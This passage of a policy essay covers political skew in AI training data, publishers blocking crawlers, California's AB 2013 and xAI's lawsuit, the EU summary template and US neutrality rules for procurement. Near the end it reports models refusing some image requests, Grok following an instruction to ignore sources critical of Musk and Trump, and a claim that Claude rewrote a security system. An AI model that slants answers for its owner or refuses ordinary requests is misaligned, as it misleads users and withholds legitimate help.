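In November 2025 Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that Common Crawl's archive held the full text of many paywalled news articles, and that AI developers had trained on them. Common Crawl replied that it doesn't go behind paywalls and collects only what is publicly accessible. These accounts can be reconciled because the crawler doesn't run the scripts that hide an article from non-subscribers, so it saves the full text wherever the server sends it to everyone.

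Reisner also reported that articles were still in the archive after their publishers had asked Common Crawl to remove them. Even if Common Crawl deleted them all now, developers would still have the copies they had downloaded.

The dispute matters politically because paywalls are most common on large sites, many of them newspapers. Longpre and colleagues found paywalls on 24.6% of the 2,000 largest domains but on only 1.6% of a random sample. Paywalled domains supplied 4.1% of the text in C4 and 10.8% of the text in Dolma. Some of that text may have come from free pages, but a paywall clearly didn't keep an outlet out of either corpus.

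### Would the refusals change a model's views?

There are gaps in each step of the argument that models become more partisan because moderate newspapers withdraw their text and partisan sites remain. The largest is that old text stays available. Over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text that Common Crawl collected before 2024 came from pages that, as of August 2025, their domains barred it from collecting. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found a similar pattern in a dataset of captioned images and suggests that owners added their refusals after Common Crawl had archived their pages.

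Refusals affect new subjects much more than old ones. A model can still learn how moderate newspapers covered gun control in 2015, but its training data may include little of their coverage of a law passed in 2026 and much more of what partisan sites wrote about it. An average political score across many long-running issues would barely reflect this difference, so auditors would need to ask about recent events separately.

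A publisher's refusal also doesn't keep out copies of its articles on other sites, which reprint them, quote them and argue with them. Blocking official websites does little to keep out Chinese state news for the same reason. But a partisan site that quotes a newspaper chooses the passage and adds its own framing, so it may preserve the newspaper's facts better than its balance. *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026) reports that data brokers have built an estimated $1 billion business reselling scraped content. British publishers have backed a law against deceptive scraping, according to *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026).

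Archives may not remain a good substitute. Pixel Envy's *The Internet Archive Is Increasingly Restricted by Publishers* quotes a count of 23 major news sites that now block the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages. The director of the archive's Wayback Machine calls the service "collateral damage" in Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Director* (2026). The blocks also hurt researchers, since much of the evidence on how refusals spread comes from old robots.txt files in that archive.

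Even with an exact list of refusals, people outside the companies couldn't work out the balance of a finished corpus, because they don't know the mixture weights. Longpre and colleagues estimate that news makes up 11.5% of C4's text and 22.9% of Dolma's. A developer that lost half its moderate news could use the remaining half twice and keep the same proportions, though with less variety. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest adjusting the sampling in this way. A developer could also leave the imbalance alone, or make it worse with a quality filter.

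*LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) tracked whether 8,082 news domains refused the crawlers that fetch pages for AI search and answers, not those that collect training data. The set of outlets still open to ChatGPT and Perplexity became less reliable on average and further right. The sites that Perplexity sent its users to became only slightly less reliable, because much of the traffic moved to other large, reliable outlets, but their political slant followed that of the available outlets more closely. A quality filter on training data might similarly protect accuracy better than political balance.

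Comparisons of corpora so far show little sign of a large political shift. Ceron and colleagues measured very similar stances in The Pile, which predates the publishers' refusals, and in Dolma 3, which includes newer pages. But Dolma 3 also contains many older pages, which could be hiding a change.

Researchers could test the effect on models' politics directly and fairly cheaply. They could take a web snapshot from before 2023, make a copy without the domains that now refuse Common Crawl, and train one small model on each version. FineWeb records the address of every page, so they could build both versions from it without collecting new data. So far, the evidence supports a change in what developers can collect, and perhaps in what they train on, but it doesn't show a change in any model's politics.

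### Choices that companies don't announce

Publishers' refusals are public, but Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, worry more about AI companies changing which sources matter without telling anyone outside. Reddit has licensed its data to OpenAI and Google for a reported $60–70 million each. In August 2026 its share of citations in ChatGPT's search answers fell from an average of 3.83% to about 0.5%, according to the analytics company Promptwatch. OpenAI gave no explanation. Paying for a source evidently doesn't commit a developer to using it in answers, and outsiders are even less likely to notice a similar change in training.

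Klonick and DiResta's example from training is Google's winning $10 million bid for the internal records of Spirit Airlines, a failed American carrier. The records include about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages. The sale was not yet final when they wrote, and nobody knows how Google would use the material. An airline's emails probably contain little about abortion or immigration, but a developer could buy a bankrupt newspaper's archive the same way and hold a large body of political writing that no rival or auditor could read. Klonick and DiResta don't measure the effect of either case or claim that either one moved a model left or right. They argue that each decision can make commercial sense while nobody examines the combined effect.

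Because these decisions affect both training and retrieval, a chatbot's citations are a poor guide to what its model learned. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five models about each of the 35 US Senate races every day for 18 days before the November 2026 election. Among news outlets, Grok relied most on the New York Times, part of the "legacy media" that Musk had accused Grok of parroting. The models had finished training well before polling day, so they had to look up current polls and candidates' latest statements. Grok's reliance on the Times therefore reflects what its search tool found and which results it cited during that period. It is very weak evidence of how much of the newspaper xAI had put in its training corpus.

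## What must developers disclose, and does it reveal their choices?

Most developers keep their training data private, so someone who thinks the data is slanted can rarely cite examples and complain, as a newspaper reader can by quoting articles to the editor. This is an accountability gap, because a few employees make choices that affect a great many people but that nobody outside the company can inspect or contest.

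Ai2 credits 19 people with acquiring or curating Olmo 3's pretraining data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that AI gained 1.2 billion consumer users in three years. Most of those people use products from bigger companies, which may have bigger data teams, but even a team of a thousand would be tiny compared with the number of users.

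California and the European Union now require developers to publish a summary of their training data. California's lawmakers were thinking mostly of consumers, and the EU's mostly of copyright holders. The summaries could still reveal choices that affect a model's politics if they are detailed enough.

### Scores for openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, has scored major developers on 100 indicators since 2023. In the 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 40.7 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney both scored 14.

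Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers replaced some indicators and demanded more useful answers on others. They also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been

(13 × 40.69 − 86) / 9 = 49.2.

But companies became less open in some ways. In 2024, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs published the computing power and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report about themselves, down from 74% a year earlier.

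Twenty of the indicators concern data. Twelve cover how a company acquired it, including the top five sources of each kind, and three cover how the company processed it. The other five cover its size, its mix of languages and domains, and whether outsiders can access or reproduce it. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclose least about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the models' effects.

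Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher. On model inputs, which include data, they averaged about five times as many points as the other companies. Business customers can question a developer before signing a contract, which people using a free chatbot can't do.

A company could score high without disclosing much about politics. The data indicators, as Wan and colleagues describe them, don't mention political content. A company could name its main sources and explain its methods in general terms without saying which newspapers its filters removed.

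### California's twelve questions

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, free or paid, and reaches back to systems released since January 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists what a developer must post on its website:

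- the sources or owners of its datasets
- how the data serves the system's purpose
- how many data points the datasets contain, in ranges if the developer prefers
- what types of data they contain
- whether they include material under copyright or other intellectual property rights
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate information about consumers
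- whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
- when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

Many of these questions allow a yes or no answer, and the law requires only a "high-level summary" and does not specify how detailed it should be. It exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government.

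AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. California would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money to do so. The attorney general had issued no guidance by January 2026, when Sokhansanj reviewed the law in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026), so developers had to guess how much to disclose.

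Developers wrote little in their summaries. OpenAI's gives one description of the data for its systems, so a reader can't tell whether the company changed its sources between two models. It sorts the data into broad groups: public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It says collection began around 2018. xAI's summary also names broad groups, including public internet data and material from third parties. Sokhansanj describes both OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries as general, and OpenAI's as especially so.

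None of this would help someone find out whether a developer had dropped conservative blogs or included New York Times articles more than once. The phrase "public internet data", for example, describes nearly every large corpus since GPT-2.

### xAI's case against the law

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, supports the law. In January xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law while the case continued. It set out its arguments in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

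The longest argument concerns trade secrets. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. xAI says its trade secrets include the sources and sizes of its datasets and how it mixes and cleans them. Its staff sign confidentiality agreements and see only the data they need. If xAI had to publish these details, rivals could copy them and the secrets would lose their value, but California offers no compensation.

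The motion's best example involves legal text. Many developers might collect rulings from court websites, while one also thinks to use Justia, a free legal database. If that developer had to disclose that it used Justia, its rivals could add the same source within days.

xAI also objects to the law's reach into the past. It began building models in early 2023, nearly a year before the bill was introduced, and says it had no reason to expect that it would have to reveal how. Sokhansanj thinks this could strengthen the claim. But he adds that the claim works only if the law actually requires companies to publish secrets, and OpenAI and Anthropic had complied with general statements. If the attorney general accepts those, xAI would have to show why its own summary would give away more.

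If California accepts vaguer summaries, the law's supporters can defend it more easily against xAI, but the public learns less from it.

xAI's second claim is that California is forcing it to speak. The First Amendment protects decisions about what not to say, including statements of fact. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which the state must show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. It relies partly on a 2024 victory by X, Musk's social network, over a California law that made platforms report on their content moderation.

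According to a state Senate analysis of AB 2013, information about training data would help people identify and reduce bias. xAI infers that California is trying to influence the views its models express by targeting their training data. It warns that developers may drop datasets they fear officials would call biased. Sokhansanj points out that the law requires developers to disclose the sources and technical features of their data, but not to report on bias.

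xAI describes datasets as the "knowledge base" that models use to reach conclusions, yet says that details about them are of little or no use to consumers. These claims are in tension, because if the data matters that much, someone who asks Grok about an election has good reason to want to know what it was trained on. xAI argues that tests of finished models are more useful, and notes that it already tests for political bias. Those tests may well help a person choose a chatbot, but they don't reveal its training data.

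Finally, xAI says the law is too vague to obey. The law doesn't define "dataset", which could mean each collection a developer downloads or the public internet as a whole. One passage covers data used to train a system and another covers data used in its "development", which might include data the developer tried and rejected. xAI says it can't tell whether its summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages.

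### The refusal in March and the appeal

District Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026 because he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry". An example about a hypothetical legal database doesn't prove that xAI itself has a secret the law would expose.

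The judge treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, meaning what businesses say about their products. Courts protect this speech less, so he applied intermediate scrutiny, a more lenient test than xAI wanted. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that he saw a "distinct possibility" of xAI winning on the speech claim, but not a likelihood. He also thought the evidence was too thin to say that xAI would probably win on vagueness, but he did not rule that the law is constitutional.

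xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, quotes its description of the ruling as "flawed from top to bottom". Its main complaint, summarised in MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), concerns the state's reason for the law. xAI says California had offered only "consumer curiosity", which the judge agreed was not enough, and that he then let the law stand because a better reason might emerge later.

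In California's July response, Attorney General Bonta argued that facts which help consumers choose between AI models are "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The state's lawyers also said that the law calls for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not named a specific secret it would have to publish. xAI replied in September that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial list of sources.

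Several groups filed briefs supporting the law. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that courts should be lenient with laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. Another brief, *XAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), asks the court to apply the test in *Zauderer*, a Supreme Court decision that generally lets governments require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts. CAIDP and a group of AI researchers say that undisclosed data can contain personal information, illegal material and test questions that a model has already seen, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

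The court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. That is hard to answer because the twelve items are a minimum and the law sets no upper limit. The court had not ruled by 28 November. Developers must publish their summaries in the meantime, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case.

A broad ruling could affect more than training data. Sokhansanj says xAI's speech argument would also threaten two newer AI transparency laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, along with ordinary disclosure rules in finance and public health. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear such damage even if xAI loses. xAI (2026) also filed a Supreme Court brief in a dispute over drug companies' disclosures, arguing that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning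 in that case put xAI's own datasets at risk.

### The European summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". Unlike California, the EU provides a template, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers use it to report the size of their training data in broad bands and their sources by type: public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, scraped web pages, user data and synthetic data. They also describe how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

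Developers must list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took from each, though small companies have a lighter rule. This is the most useful disclosure for studying politics because researchers could sort the listed domains by political leaning. A complete list should cover most of the scraped text, since a few domains can supply most of a web corpus, as they did in OpenWebText.

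The EU began enforcing the requirement on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, is looking into whether companies have complied, and those that haven't risk fines, according to a Euractiv report cited in *GPAI Training Transparency*. In that project, researchers at Dublin's AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) find and grade the summaries.

Even finding developers' disclosures is hard, because there is no agreed place to publish them. In March 2026, Euractiv reported that researchers were having trouble locating many of them. By late 2026, AIAL had found 80 and graded 64, scoring transparency and usefulness separately.

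| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 (NVIDIA) | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

Only 11 of the 64 summaries earned a B+ or better for usefulness, and 27 earned a D+ or worse, including all six graded summaries from OpenAI and all eight from Anthropic. AIAL complains that the information is vague and incomplete, which limits what copyright holders can do with it. The usefulness grades may therefore be a better measure of whether an author could find her own book than of whether a researcher could study political balance.

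AIAL also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which it found none. Google made 14 of them and IBM made four. AIAL has found no summaries from IBM, even though IBM topped the transparency index. AIAL calls the list preliminary, and some summaries may exist on pages it has not found.

xAI's results differ in the opposite direction. It tied for last place in the index and is suing California, yet AIAL rates its Grok 4.5 summary as more useful than those for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. The index and the EU grades measure different things in different years, so the contrast proves little. But a company that volunteers almost nothing did fill in a form when the law supplied one.

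### Four choices under each law

Suppose a developer makes four changes to its corpus, and each happens to remove or outweigh writing by people who support rent control. It adds "eviction" to a word blocklist to catch spam from debt-relief firms, but this also removes tenants' accounts of losing their homes. It trains a quality classifier on economics textbooks. It includes each business press article five times. It has a model rewrite a tenants' forum as encyclopaedia articles that omit most of the complaints.

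The table gives the least that the developer would have to reveal.

| Choice | Under California's law | Under the EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Word blocklist | That it cleaned the data, and why | General measures against illegal content |
| Quality classifier | That it processed the data, and why | Nothing specific |
| Mixture weight | Sizes of datasets, in ranges | Total size, in a broad band |
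| Rewritten source | That it used synthetic data | Which model generated the data |

The developer could tell California that it had used the blocklist and the classifier to remove spam and poorly written text and make its model more reliable. That would be true, but it wouldn't reveal that the filters had also removed tenants' stories. The EU asks about removing illegal content, but those stories are legal. The list of scraped domains wouldn't help much either, because it ranks sites by how much the developer took from them and doesn't show which pages a later filter dropped.

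Neither law would reveal the mixture weight. Say the corpus has 3 trillion tokens, of which the business press supplies 100 billion. Used once, it makes up 3.3% of training. Used five times, it makes up

(5 × 100 billion) / (3,000 billion + 400 billion) = 14.7%.

Repeating some datasets during training can affect a corpus's political balance more than most filters do. But repetition doesn't change the datasets' sizes, so the developer could give California identical answers with or without it. For the EU, the token totals with and without repetition both fall in the band from 1 billion to 10 trillion.

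The EU template is most informative about the rewritten forum. SpaceXAI's August summary for Grok 4.5 names Grok 4.3 as one of the models that generated its synthetic data, whereas California's law requires developers to disclose only whether they used such data. But the EU doesn't require developers to disclose the instructions they gave the model or list the texts it rewrote, so xAI could carry out Musk's plan to rewrite its corpus and still complete the form correctly. A developer might also argue that a lightly rewritten web page doesn't count as synthetic data.

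The EU list could reveal cruder choices, such as never collecting anything from conservative newspapers, because those papers would be missing from a complete list. It would not reveal the exclusion if the developer scraped the papers and later removed them.

A summary of training data can be accurate and still reveal little. Google could have truthfully said that it removed offensive language from its C4 corpus, but readers would not have learned that its word list also removed harmless pages. Dodge and colleagues had to rebuild the corpus to find those pages.

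### Why publication may change little

Better summaries would change a developer's choices only if someone with some power over the company understood them and objected. California argues that consumers can play this role by comparing systems and picking another. This might work for privacy, since a person could avoid a chatbot trained on users' conversations. It works less well for politics, because Ceron and colleagues found that four open corpora had very similar political stances. A consumer who disliked a model trained on one might find a model trained on another no different.

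xAI is right that few people could judge a dataset from a technical description. They don't all need to, because journalists and researchers can do it for them, as the Washington Post did with C4. But the Post had a full list of domains to work with, and no journalist can do much with "public internet data".

The index gives some idea of how companies respond to public embarrassment. It prompted some disclosure in 2024, when companies revealed new facts on about 17 indicators each, but for most of them the effect didn't last. Of the six developers that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI led in 2023, but by 2025 Meta was last and OpenAI second to last. Five leading American developers now rank in the middle of the index, and Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid the bottom but have little reason to aim for the top. They don't expect market forces to make companies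 more open about several of these subjects, and they raise legislation as a possibility.

The public also can't easily check whether a disclosure is complete. In a copyright case against Meta in September 2026, the company identified nine magazine issues, from a 17-year period, that it had used in training. The judge called the idea that there were only nine "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Someone reading a summary on a company's website doesn't have the lawyers and court that helped those plaintiffs question the disclosure.

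Even a complete summary would close only half of the accountability gap. California can act against developers that fail to publish, and the EU can fine them, but neither law gives readers a way to contest a choice once it is public. A tenants' group that somehow learned about the word "eviction" could write to the developer but might not get a reply.

Disclosure could also make developers' choices of data worse. xAI, which is trying to defeat the law, warns that developers will drop sources that officials dislike. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but it is plausible, because a firm that expects a hostile state attorney general to read its list of domains may find it easier to leave out a controversial outlet than to defend including it.

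### Reasons for secrecy

Competition is the reason developers give most openly for withholding details about their training data, and it is a strong reason for some information. Finding the right mixture of sources takes many test runs, and a rival could copy the result from a single line of text. Unusual sources are also valuable. The argument is weaker for a list of banned words, which any competent team could write quickly, and for web sources that everyone already uses.

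Copyright gives developers another reason to say little. Anthropic settled one lawsuit over its training data for $1.5 billion, and a precise list of sources would show other authors and publishers whom to sue. This risk explains much of the vagueness, but it is a poor argument for keeping the information from the public, because authors are among the people disclosure laws are meant to help.

Filters also work less well once people know how to evade them. A spammer who knew that a classifier favoured clear explanations could write propaganda in that style, and the people behind the Pravda network have shown that they will publish millions of articles. This is a good reason to keep current filters confidential. The reason is somewhat weaker after training ends, because nobody can add pages to a finished corpus, but developers often reuse the same filters for the next one.

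None of these reasons prevents a developer from publishing what its filters did. It could report, for example, that a quality classifier kept 41% of pages from left-leaning news sites and 38% of pages from right-leaning ones, without releasing the classifier or naming any site. Under the pass-rate rule, those two numbers are enough to calculate how far the balance moved. Neither law requires developers to disclose them. Someone would still have to classify sites as left- or right-leaning, but researchers already use several published ratings for this.

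### Other ways to open the data

The most thorough remedy is for developers to publish both the corpus and the code, as Ai2 does, so that anyone can rerun a filter and see what it removed. AIAL also gave several of its best grades to open projects, including Apertus. But open corpora reveal most about the models trained on them, which relatively few people use. The companies behind the most widely used chatbots don't publish their corpora, and doing so would expose them to rivals and copyright claims.

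A confidential audit would let an independent examiner see the real data and publish only the findings. Courts already do something similar in copyright cases through protective orders, which xAI cites in its own motion. These orders let the other side's lawyers use training data without making it public. Similarly, SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the safety information they publish, and the state leaves those secrets out of its own reports. Sokhansanj notes that such protections reduce the risk of a trade secret claim, but may also make a law less revealing.

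For political content, it matters a great deal who the auditor works for. Chinese inspectors can already ask a company to explain where its training data came from, under rules about what a model may say. An American or European official with the same access could quietly press a developer to favour one side, and the secrecy of the audit would make this harder to notice. University researchers or an auditor acceptable to several parties would be safer, provided they could publish their results without the company's approval. They would need to see the pages a filter removed as well as those it kept, because they couldn't tell from the finished corpus what was missing.

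Search tools offer a middle course. Ai2's OLMoTrace finds passages in Ai2's training data that match a model's answer word for word. A closed developer could offer a narrower tool that returned only counts, such as how many pages from a newspaper's domain were in the corpus and how many times training used them. An editor could then check whether a model had learned from her paper, and a researcher could compare hundreds of outlets without reading anyone's articles. The tool would have to count repeated use, or the mixture weights would stay hidden. Developers of closed models have little wish to build such a tool, probably because copyright lawyers would be eager to use it.

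## Can a government require political neutrality without controlling the data?

California and the EU require developers to describe their training data. Since 2025, the US federal government has instead made political neutrality a condition of buying a language model. Its rules mostly concern a model's answers, which leaves developers free to choose their own pretraining data.

### A ban on intentional bias

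President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

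The word "intentionally" seems to exclude most of the ways curation shifts a political balance. Google didn't set out to remove debates on same-sex marriage when it applied a list of banned words to C4. An engineer who picks a quality classifier for its benchmark scores hasn't made a partisan judgement, even if the classifier drops more of one side's pages. The case is less clear if the developer later measures the skew and keeps the classifier, because the order doesn't define "intentionally" and lawyers often distinguish between wanting a result and knowingly accepting it.

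An unintended skew could still break the truth-seeking principle, which has no test of intent. For example, a developer's filters might remove most reporting on a strike and lead the model to give false answers about it. But a model can get every fact right and still present one side's arguments better than the other's.

The order also makes an exception for judgments that users can see. It told the White House budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A vendor could perhaps sell a model with openly conservative or progressive instructions, though the ban on favouring dogmas might still rule that out. Disclosure works for a system prompt because a user can read one in a few minutes, but a slant in several trillion tokens of pretraining data is hard for anyone to see.

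### What agencies may ask about pretraining

The budget office issued its instructions on 11 December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, lists four things that agencies must request whenever they seek to buy a language model:

- the policy on acceptable use
- a summary "card" describing the model, the system or the data
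- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

A data card could describe the pretraining corpus, but Vought, the office's director, notes that vendors seldom produce all three types of card. So a vendor with only a model card could meet the minimum without describing its corpus in any detail.

Agencies may ask for more if they think a use calls for it, such as a chatbot that serves the public. Pretraining comes up only in these optional requests. An agency can ask what a developer did in pretraining or post-training that would affect the "factuality and grounding" of answers, which is narrower than asking about political balance. It can also ask for system prompts, the types of output that safety filters restrict, results of bias tests, and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. Those changes could reveal a good deal about a model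 from a company that follows China's data rules.

Vought tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data, such as model weights. A developer would probably call its data sources and mixture weights sensitive too. xAI already describes its own as trade secrets in its case against California.

The memo is stricter about models the government develops itself. An agency that develops a language model and applies the memo to it should document, at a minimum, how it pretrained the model. The memo sets no such minimum for vendors, although many more people may use their models.

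Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to write these requirements into their purchasing policies. The memo exempts national security systems and models under free open-source licences, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to both where they can. If a vendor breaks the terms and refuses to fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and, under the executive order, charge the vendor for removing the model. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

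### A contract clause in three versions

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, had to turn the two principles into contract language. It published its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), on 6 March. *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (Gibson Dunn, 2026) quotes the draft's neutrality terms, which closely follow the order's wording. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the March draft with GSA's June revision.

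| Version | What the contractor had to do | How it dealt with ideology |
|---|---|---|
| March draft | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | Banned manipulation in favour of dogmas, with DEI as the example |
| June draft | Ensure compliance | Banned manipulation in favour of any "ideological dogma", including through the choice of training data |
| Final clause | Use "reasonable efforts" to make the model factual and objective | Dropped the ban but let the government test for "unsolicited ideological content" |

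The June draft came closest to regulating the corpus. It listed training data selection, fine-tuning, retrieval and system prompts as ways ideological content might enter a model. Pullin and colleagues thought this list would make the ban harder to evade. GSA also wanted to run unannounced tests and to reveal its benchmarks only if it took action against a contractor.

Companies objected that they would be held responsible for choices they hadn't made. Many federal contractors resell or build on another company's model and have never seen its training data. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a contractors' group saying that its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, whose platform runs other developers' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

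GSA backed down on most of this. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" a model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The word "train" could cover the choice of data, but the clause no longer mentions that choice. Contractors must also report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias in a model's outputs.

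The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking still to come, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause creates a category of "fully open" models, whose makers publish their training data as well as their code and weights, and exempts these models from some requirements about foreign control. That gives developers a small reason to publish their training data, though the exemption is unrelated to politics.

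The Pentagon issued its own guidance the next day. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo with templates for choosing what to ask vendors, requesting the documents and writing the principles into contracts. Compliance is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risks of a purchase. Two Pentagon offices could therefore buy the same model and ask very different questions about its training.

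None of these accounts mentions a contract that the government refused or ended because a model was politically biased. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the March draft followed the government's public break with Anthropic, but doesn't say that neutrality caused the break. The rules' effect is hard to judge without such a case, because developers may have quietly changed their models or found that they already complied.

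### Vance's speech and Molloy's reply

Vice President JD Vance returned to the subject on 1 December 2026 in a speech at Samford University in Alabama about the Republican Party's defeat in the midterm elections. webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026) quotes him as saying that, with the possible exception of Elon Musk, the creators of virtually every powerful model are "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics". Without accountability to the American people, he said, "they will embed their worldview into every search, every chat, and every response". He added that they "will filter the information they want you to see".

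The executive order makes a similar case from examples. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in its images because, according to the order, its developer had trained it to put DEI ahead of accuracy. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for people of other races. The order concludes that the government has an obligation not to buy models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas".

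The conservative complaint has some support. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every corpus they sampled, and seven of the eight models in *PoliticsBench* leaned left. But this doesn't show that developers intended the result. Conservative engineers who started with the same web pages and tried to raise the same benchmark scores would probably end up with much the same corpus. Vance's explanation fits post-training better, because developers decide which answers to reward at that stage.

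His own example also concerns a model's behaviour more than its data. He said Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it couldn't report an intruder's race or gender. If that happened as he described, post-training is a more likely cause than a gap in the pretraining data.

Molloy (2026) replied in The New Republic on 5 December with *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*. In her subheading, she mocks Vance's exception for Musk, "the one guy who's been caught doing it". She has some grounds for this. For example, Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions, and an instruction that xAI called unauthorised told Grok to ignore sources critical of him and Trump. In the remarks that webindia123 quotes, Vance offered no comparable evidence about how the other developers handle political sources.

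However, her point is about consistency and doesn't show that the other companies' models are balanced. A critic could accept that Musk's company has interfered with its chatbot and still want Google or OpenAI to correct a leftward lean in their models.

Vance's complaint is also broader than the order. He spoke of every chat, while the order covers only what federal agencies buy and says the government should be hesitant to regulate models sold to everyone else. Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Vance warns of political bias in AI models* that Vance presented the problem as a threat to free speech. Any remedy would need a definition of a balanced model, and perhaps of a balanced corpus.

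### What would a neutral corpus contain?

The simplest standard is to train on text as it exists, removing only spam and broken pages. The advantage is that no official or engineer would have to judge anyone's politics. But the text a developer can collect already reflects other people's choices. Common Crawl ranks sites by their links, some publishers block crawlers, and the Chinese government scripts news articles. Even to remove duplicates, a developer must decide how much weight to give widely copied text. This standard also gives more weight to whoever publishes the most, including propagandists with millions of machine-generated articles.

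A rule requiring equal shares of left-wing and right-wing text would stop one side from outweighing the other by volume. The rule is easy to state and, if the text is labeled, easy to check. Its main weakness is that it assumes politics has two sides, an assumption American parties encourage. A libertarian essay against both drug laws and welfare spending doesn't fit either side well, and a French or Indian article may fit neither. The rule also treats the current positions of two parties as the limits of reasonable debate, so the required corpus would change whenever a party changed its position.

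A third option is to match public opinion. If 60% of people support a policy, 60% of the documents that take a side would support it too. To reach a target share p, the developer would use each supporting document

copies = [p / (1 − p)] × (opposing documents / supporting documents)

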